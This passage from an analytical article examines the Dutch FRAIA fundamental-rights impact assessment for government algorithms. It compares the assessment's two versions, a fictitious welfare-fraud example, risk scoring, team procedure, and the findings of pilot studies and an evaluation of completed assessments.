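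This sliding scale has a background in the "law of balancing" that the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy formulated in *A Theory of Constitutional Rights*, under which the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. Alexy also graded interferences as light, moderate or serious. The notes to version 1 cite him for the link between a right's core and the demands on the justification. They trace the three grades loosely to earlier work by Janneke Gerards, including a 2018 paper on core rights, and to a 2020 article by the legal scholar Heleen Janssen on assessing automated decision-making. Since Gerards also co-wrote FRAIA, the roadmap is partly a practical version of her earlier research.

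### The welfare-fraud example

Version 1 includes a fictitious example of a completed roadmap for an algorithm that predicts social security fraud. The algorithm's aims are to combat fraud, use public money well and work efficiently. The example covers three rights.

| | Data protection | No indirect discrimination by national origin | Effective remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific legislation | GDPR | General Equal Treatment Act | General Administrative Law Act |
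| Seriousness | See DPIA | Red | Green |
| Suitable? | See DPIA | Yes | Yes |
| Necessary? | See DPIA | Yes, with mitigating measures | Yes, with extra attention to explanation |
| Balance | See DPIA | Fails | Passes |

The team does not assess data protection in the roadmap because the GDPR already regulates it in detail, and the DPIA covers the remaining steps.

Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, as when a rule about language mostly affects people of foreign origin. Here the algorithm leads officials to check certain groups for fraud sooner than others. The interference is rated red because such checks can be strongly stigmatising and national origin is a suspect ground. The algorithm is still suitable and, with mitigating measures, necessary. It fails at step 7 because, even with those measures, the harm to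 a protected group would be greater than the benefits can justify.

By contrast, the team grades the interference with the right to an effective remedy green and accepts it. People can still challenge a decision and receive enough information to do so, although they may find it harder to know exactly what to contest.

The organisation must justify each interference, so one failed balance is enough to reject the proposal. The algorithm would have passed if the roadmap had stopped after step 6. After a rejection, the team can look for further measures or an alternative and repeat the process.

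The example is much less helpful on evidence. Under suitability, the entry for the red interference is only "Yes because" followed by dots. A new team can see what a completed table looks like, but not how much proof a serious interference requires, which is probably harder to learn.

### The same algorithm in version 2

In version 2, the team identifies the same three rights and then considers existing law before anything else. It checks whether the algorithm is a high-risk AI system (4.2.1) and, if so, plans a separate check against the AI Act. The form cites Chapter 2 of the Act for the requirements, but they are in Chapter III, and Chapter II contains the prohibitions. For data protection (4.2.2), the team carries out the DPIA separately and then enters the main answers in FRAIA.

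The lawyer next turns to equal-treatment law (4.2.3). This law does not always cover one-sided government acts such as fines, but Gerards and colleagues note that its ban on discrimination by race or ethnicity does apply to social security. The lawyer must therefore test whether the disadvantage meets the Act's conditions for justification, using European case law and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' framework for risk profiles. Those conditions roughly match steps 3 to 7 of version 1. On the facts of the example, the algorithm should also fail when the lawyer applies the Act.

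For the right to an effective remedy (4.2.4), administrative law and the related case law will probably resolve the question. The general test in 4.3 to 4.5 applies only where legislation and case law leave gaps. For example, if the fraud algorithm disadvantaged people of a particular religion and the equal-treatment statutes did not cover that situation, the team would have to rely on general provisions such as Article 1 of the Dutch constitution and assess seriousness, suitability and necessity itself.

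This order spares the team from reasoning from first principles about something that parliament or a court has already decided, and makes its answer more likely to survive a legal challenge. But the form lacks clear instructions for what to do when the answer is no. In 4.4.2 and 4.5.4, which belong to the general test, a negative answer means the team must redesign the project. When the lawyer finds a conflict with equal-treatment law in 4.2.3, however, the only suggested response is to make an action point if necessary. A competent lawyer would presumably stop the project, but nothing on the form prevents it from reaching the closing part.

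In the closing part, the team lists the interests that the algorithm serves and harms (task A), writes its advice, including whether and why the balance is reasonable (B), and lists the residual risks for the responsible official (C). The instructions to Part 4 list 4.1, 4.2 and 4.6 as the most important questions in practice, but there is no question 4.6. The reference may be left over from a draft in which balancing was still in Part 4.

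Another problem is that Task A refers to answers on seriousness, effectiveness and necessity, which a team that skipped 4.3 to 4.5 does not have. The team can use the guidance on seriousness to fill some of the gap, but it then has to do part of the skipped work.

### Objections to grading and balancing

In version 1, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations acknowledges that nobody can objectively measure how serious an interference is or how much a right weighs against a policy aim. It says the team should therefore discuss the grade openly and explain its choice in a way others can follow. In version 2, Gerards and colleagues rely on "intersubjectivity", meaning that team members reach a conclusion together through discussion.

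That answer is partly fair. Judges have no unit for privacy either, and written reasons give outsiders something specific to disagree with. But judges are independent of the parties, and a higher court can overturn their rulings. FRAIA team members usually work for the organisation that wants the algorithm, and their choice of grade affects every later step. If they choose yellow where red would be right, they will need less evidence of suitability, search less thoroughly for alternatives and accept a weaker aim.

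Version 2 makes this mistake less likely, because it puts existing law first and treats discrimination on a protected ground as almost always serious. The team's own judgement matters most where legislators and courts have given no answer, and those cases are likely to be the most difficult.

Another objection is that the closing balance lists the organisation's costs alongside fundamental rights. Gerards and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compare interests as different as cost savings, efficiency, privacy and environmental impact in a fully rational way. They see an advantage in including them all, because the team can then also consider harm that does not involve a fundamental right. The mixture is not entirely new, since efficiency was already an aim in version 1's fraud example.

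The list could still mislead a team, because several modest savings may look substantial next to a single right. In law, the organisation has to justify the restriction, and a saving counts only if it serves an aim that the law recognises. Under Article 10 of the Convention, for example, saving staff time is not in itself a permitted reason to restrict expression.

The general test offers some protection, since the team must reject an algorithm that is not effective or necessary enough to justify the seriousness of the interference. In the blood donation example, Gerards and colleagues prefer a sufficiently reliable laboratory test to the algorithm, even if the test costs slightly more. But a team that relied on existing law may have skipped these questions. The closing part would be safer if it stated that no saving can make up for an unlawful interference.

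### Comparison with risk scoring

Other assessments put more emphasis on how likely the harm is. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have developed one in which the organisation doing the assessment uses scenarios to assess the severity and likelihood of each impact, according to ECNL's *Fundamental rights impact assessments*. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) calls the temptation to turn the assessment into a simple checklist dangerous.

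The simplest form of risk scoring rates severity and likelihood and multiplies the two numbers. On scales from 1 to 5, wrongly stopping a family's benefit might score 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood, while sending people a confusing letter might score 1 for severity and 5 for likelihood. Both risks then score 5, though few people would consider them equally acceptable. The score also does not show whether the aim justifies the risk. In FRAIA, wrongly stopping the benefit would probably count as a serious interference even if it happened rarely, and the organisation would need a strong justification for it.

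FRAIA has the opposite weakness, because Part 4 has no separate question about the likelihood of an interference in either version, although Data School, Utrecht University, includes likelihood in its summary of the assessment. In the closing part of version 2, the team states how likely the benefit is for the interests that the algorithm serves, but only how concrete and how weighty the harmed interests are. Two algorithms could receive the same grade even if one wrongly stopped benefit payments for one family in ten and the other for one in ten thousand.

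*Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR’s DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2025) treats the assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act as a matter of identifying risks of harm, and the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A public body that uses FRAIA for this assessment should therefore estimate likelihood when it describes harmful effects in question 3.5.2, even though the form does not explicitly require it. The estimate would also help the team compare likely benefits with likely harm in the closing part.

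## The team dialogue and what evaluations found

In most public bodies, no single employee could fill in a whole FRAIA well. In the municipality that wants a model to choose home visits, the data scientist knows the model's error rate, the inspectors know what happens during a visit, and the lawyer knows which differences in treatment the law allows. Suppose the model gives a higher score to people who have missed appointments. The data scientist may see a useful predictor, while an inspector knows that many of these people had moved house and never got the appointment letter. They would probably notice the problem only if they discussed the model.

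Gerards and colleagues therefore advise organisations to have a team carry out the assessment, as in a DEDA session. Discussion matters even more in Part 4, where the team has to agree on how serious an interference is.

### The procedure in version 2

A project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer must take part in the dialogue. Gerards and colleagues recommend a group of four to seven people in one room, with a discussion leader. Depending on the part of the assessment, the organisation can add a policy expert, the client who ordered the algorithm, an ethics adviser, the head of information security or an outside developer. At least two participants must understand the technology well enough to question it, because otherwise everyone would depend on one colleague's account. A small municipality with only one data scientist may have to borrow a second. The supplier could send someone, but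 that person would have an interest in the outcome.

The discussion leader watches the time and should have no stake in the case. Before the first session, the organisation collects existing documents and checks that they clearly describe the algorithm's purpose and how it works, since the team will soon get stuck without this. During the session, one person types the answers into the form on a screen that everyone can see, and the group approves each answer before moving on. If the team cannot answer a question, it records an action point and who will deal with it.

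The form suggests two hours for Parts 1 and 2, and two hours for Part 3 and the brainstorm about rights. The lawyer then researches the relevant legislation, and the team meets for another hour to finish Part 4 and write its advice. Parts 1 and 2 contain 23 or 24 questions for a purely rule-based or purely self-learning algorithm, so the team has about five minutes per question, including typing the answer. The guidance recommends slightly more time, either two three-hour sessions or three two-hour sessions, ideally one or two weeks apart. It also recommends doing the assessment while the organisation can still change the algorithm.

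### The official's decision

The responsible official or politician must consciously accept or reject each residual risk on the team's list. In the home visits example, one risk might be that the model still selects residents of one neighbourhood too often, even after the developers have removed postcodes from the data. An official who accepts this risk can later be held to account for it, whereas it would be unfair to hold the data scientist to account.

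The form has a text box for the residual risks but none for the official's name, decision or reasons. A completed FRAIA can list a serious risk without recording that anyone accepted it. The instructions also leave open what happens after a rejection. Organisations would do well to add a signed decision themselves. In their interviews about version 1, Blijden and colleagues found that not everyone knew who the completed document was meant for, or how its results should be used in the decision.

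### Whether affected citizens take part

A table in Version 1 shows which parts each of 16 roles, from project leader to HR staff member, should attend. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations assigns the project leader, the legal adviser and the domain expert to all four parts, but a citizen panel and an interest group to only one part each. The Part 1 questions on the problem, the objective and public values list the panel and the group as "possibly" involved. The ministry's reasons for inviting citizens are that they offer other points of view early on and that their involvement can build support for the algorithm.

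The table in version 2 has nine roles, including one for outside stakeholders such as interest groups and citizens' representatives. They can join the sessions or give their views separately. The guidance also mentions the stakeholder process in HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights. In question 3.5.4, the team must describe how the people affected can have a say and whether the organisation actively involves them.

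Neither version makes participation a condition for using the algorithm. A team could answer 3.5.4 with "they have no say" and carry on. With version 2, anyone who reads the completed form can at least see that citizens were absent. But the procedure does not guarantee that the team will hear from a welfare recipient, who might know things about a home visit that nobody in the municipality does.

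### The pilots

In 2023 the ministry commissioned Utrecht University and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a group of technology specialists within central government, to guide organisations through version 1. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifteen pilots that followed. It dates the sessions to 2023, but Blijden and colleagues place them in autumn 2023 and spring 2024.

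Eight of the algorithms came from municipalities and two from provinces. The others came from the tax authority, the military police, the Education Inspectorate, the digital government agency Logius and the Open State Foundation, a non-profit. The foundation had not quite finished its pilot when the report appeared. The organisers at first invited only municipalities but received too few applications, and they had trouble filling the places even after widening the invitation. The algorithms ranged from simple business rules to machine learning, and nearly all already existed.

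A standard pilot consisted of a half-hour intake, three sessions totalling five hours, and a half-hour evaluation with a fixed list of questions. Part 4 got one hour, so a team that identified three rights and took each through the remaining six steps of the roadmap would have had about three minutes per step. The Gilde told participants at the intake that they would not complete a full, in-depth FRAIA, and the university in principle did not have access to the finished documents. The pilots therefore provide evidence about how people experienced the sessions, but very little about the quality of the assessments.

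Participants mostly had a good experience. According to Straatman and colleagues, those who had doubted the usefulness of the sessions were always pleasantly surprised. They valued hearing how colleagues in other roles made decisions, and said they better understood why fundamental rights and ethics needed discussion. Some teams found serious ethical problems in algorithms that did not affect any fundamental right, and had to take the case back to the people responsible.

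Participants also complained that the process took a lot of time, that it was hard to find a date that suited everyone, and that some questions seemed irrelevant or open to several interpretations. Many did not at first see the difference between public values and fundamental rights. Organisations often could not tell when an answer was good enough, and some were unsure whether their technology counted as an algorithm. Five hours was ample for many cases but too short for others, especially if the team still had choices to make about the algorithm.

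Sessions had between three and twenty people. In large groups, a few people did most of the talking while others wondered why they were there. One participant said, "I have been told to attend these sessions". Small groups answered the questions faster but had nobody to challenge them on some topics. The facilitators disagreed about the ideal size and settled on an average of four to eight. They also found that people who attended online struggled to join the conversation, and that an outside moderator could more easily ask basic questions about things the team took for granted. Outside developers helped with the technical questions, but several said they would have to charge the client for their time.

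At the intake, organisations questioned what a citizens' panel would add. The list of roles present at the pilots does include "citizen", but it leaves out duplicates, so it does not show how many citizens took part or in how many pilots.

Straatman and colleagues recommended a quick scan to determine which algorithms need a full FRAIA. They also recommended integrating the FRAIA with the DPIA, making the questions clearer, using independent facilitators, and creating a government-wide pool of trainers for small organisations. They advised against skipping whole parts. One organisation had suggested starting with Part 4 to find out whether the other parts were necessary, but the facilitators thought a team could not draw conclusions from Part 4 alone.

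In 2025, Muis, Straatman and Kamphorst published recommendations based on facilitating fifteen FRAIA projects in the Dutch public sector, very probably the same ones. They wanted practitioners to form an informal community to share practical advice, which participants had often asked for during the pilots. The article is useful to someone leading a session, but it hardly counts as independent confirmation, because Muis and Straatman both helped write FRAIA and the pilot report.

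This involvement matters because participants may have been polite when giving their opinions to the people who had just guided them, some of whom had also written the tool. The organisations had also volunteered, which Straatman and colleagues acknowledge may have made the feedback more positive and the algorithms less controversial than average. There was also no comparison with other methods, so an equally well-led discussion of a DPIA might have impressed people just as much. The complaints are more convincing than the praise, since neither the participants nor the makers had much reason to exaggerate them.

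### The evaluation of completed assessments

Blijden and colleagues, of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, studied the completed assessment documents, which the pilots had not covered. The ministry invited dozens of organisations to take part, and five public bodies supplied ten completed version 1 assessments and six privacy assessments (DPIAs and similar documents). The ministry did not see any of these documents. The researchers also interviewed the five bodies, one of which replied in writing, and spoke to another organisation that had carried out a FRAIA but did not supply it.

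They graded all 57 answers in each document, 570 in total. An answer was "complete" if it covered every element of the question with reasons a reader could follow, "sufficient" if it covered the main elements with little support, and "incomplete" if it was missing, irrelevant or too vague. They used "other" mostly for answers they could not read, because the text boxes in some PDFs no longer scrolled and cut off the text.

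| | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 (why) | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| Part 2 (what) | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| Part 3 (how) | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| Part 4 (fundamental rights) | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

Weighted by the number of questions in each part, about 47% of the answers were complete and 30%, or roughly 170, were incomplete. Four of the ten documents were of high quality, with full, reasoned answers to most questions. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords.

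Some gaps occurred early and affected everything after them. Three documents did not make clear what problem the algorithm should solve, so a reader could not judge whether it was necessary. Four gave an incomplete legal basis, and six did not explain who would be responsible once developers had finished the algorithm. In Part 2, teams understood "bias" differently: some described the quality of their data, some listed the indicators they used, and some discussed discrimination. Teams also answered questions about substance by describing procedure, for example by naming the person who checks the data without giving the result of the check.

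The grades are fairly generous. When asked how open they could be about the algorithm, several teams answered "very open" and described their communication plan as publication in the Algorithm Register. Blijden and colleagues nearly always graded such answers as sufficient or better, but note that the content was often weak. They also gave credit for information that appeared only in the accompanying privacy assessment, so some FRAIAs would have scored lower on their own.

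All six privacy assessments were reasonable to excellent, and a thorough one could accompany a hasty FRAIA. This suggests that carelessness alone does not explain the weak FRAIAs. Public bodies have had years of practice with data protection and can consult guidelines from the Dutch regulator and its European counterparts, but they have much less experience and guidance to draw on for other fundamental rights.

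### What went wrong in Part 4

The documents differed most in Part 4, which every organisation found the hardest. In the good ones, teams named the rights at stake, linked them to specific legal provisions and looked at the interference from the point of view of the people affected. They gave evidence for their claims about effectiveness and considered alternatives, including other settings for the algorithm and solutions without technology.

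In the weaker documents, teams discussed only some of the rights, cited the wrong provisions or contradicted their own earlier answers. Some wrongly inferred that the algorithm was effective merely because it improved on the old way of working. If inspectors used to find an incorrect payment in 2 of every 100 household visits and now find one in 4 of every 100, the algorithm has doubled their success rate, but they still find nothing wrong in the other 96. Teams most often left the necessity test incomplete, mainly because they had not looked into alternatives or mitigating measures. Without these answers, a team cannot make a convincing case in the final balance.

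Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford specialist outside advice. Several had hired someone to guide the process, but that person mainly kept the sessions running, which cannot make up for a team's lack of legal knowledge. Blijden and colleagues could not always link the amount of guidance to the quality of the document.

In the interviews, organisations also said that the mixed team worked reasonably well in the earlier parts but was less useful in Part 4, where people soon began to argue from their own position or interests. The conversation sometimes turned more quickly to the rights the algorithm would benefit. Teams made a similar mistake in Part 3, often describing the effects on citizens from the organisation's perspective. Organisations were still working out how to involve the groups affected.

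This weakens the case for relying on team discussion in the legal test. Colleagues from different departments bring different expertise and may disagree about many things, but they may still share an interest in the project going ahead. They do not represent the people whose rights the project would interfere with.

### Poor documents after useful conversations

Blijden and colleagues warn against judging a FRAIA by its paperwork alone. All the organisations told them that the assessment had started an ethical conversation and made staff more aware of how they used algorithms. Before FRAIA, the organisations had held such conversations much less or not at all. The written assessment did not always include good points from the sessions. One or two specialists can also write an excellent assessment while their colleagues remain unaware of the issues.

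A team could plausibly learn a lot and write down little, especially if the minute-taker knows little about algorithms. But the evidence that the conversations were useful comes from the organisations that held them. The researchers did not attend the sessions or measure whether any algorithm became better or fairer. Their interview questions included one on whether an organisation had ever concluded from a FRAIA that it could not use an algorithm. The answers would have been a good test, but the researchers do not report them.

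A useful conversation also helps only the people who were present. The official who has to accept the residual risks, a colleague who takes over the algorithm two years later, and a resident who challenges a decision all need the reasons in writing. Six of the ten documents were inadequate for these readers in important places, however much the teams had learned.

The evaluation's ten documents from five volunteers cannot show how good FRAIAs are in general, and Blijden and colleagues present their percentages only as a description of this sample. Organisations that were proud of their work may have been more willing to share it, so the average FRAIA could be worse. The researchers also checked only whether the answers fitted the questions and were consistent, not whether they matched the real systems, so a detailed and well-argued answer could still be false.

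### Which recommendations version 2 meets

Version 2 meets some of the evaluation's recommendations, partly because users had made the same complaints during the pilots, but it was not a response to the evaluation.

| Recommendation | Made after | Met in version 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Meet in person, with an independent discussion leader | Pilots | Yes |
| Revise the list of roles and add action points | Pilots | Yes |
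| Align the questions with Article 27 | Both | Yes, as far as possible before the EU template |
| Explain what bias is | Evaluation | Yes, with examples in the guidance |
| Remove overlapping questions | Evaluation | Partly, mainly in Part 2 |
| Put the citizen's perspective first | Evaluation | Partly |
| Shorten the assessment | Evaluation | No, it has more questions |
| Add a quick scan to decide who needs a FRAIA | Both | No |
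| Integrate FRAIA with the DPIA | Pilots | No, but teams can reuse answers |
| Provide guidelines and model answers for fields such as fraud and education | Evaluation | No |

The ministry would have to provide some of these things outside the form. Blijden and colleagues wanted it to develop the guidelines with the data protection regulator and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, and to create a safe setting where organisations could learn from each other's assessments. Organisations are reluctant to share their assessments, partly because they can contain confidential information.

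Version 2 treats the citizen's perspective inconsistently. The list of harms in Part 3 should draw attention to the people affected, but a team that tends to dwell on the benefits will have plenty of opportunity to do so in the brainstorm about rights and the closing balance.

The most promising change for Part 4 is that a lawyer now researches the legislation between sessions, so the group no longer has to work out the law in an hour. Its success depends on who fills the role, because the table of roles also allows a privacy officer or data protection officer, and Blijden and colleagues found that organisations already knew data protection law fairly well but lacked knowledge of the other rights.
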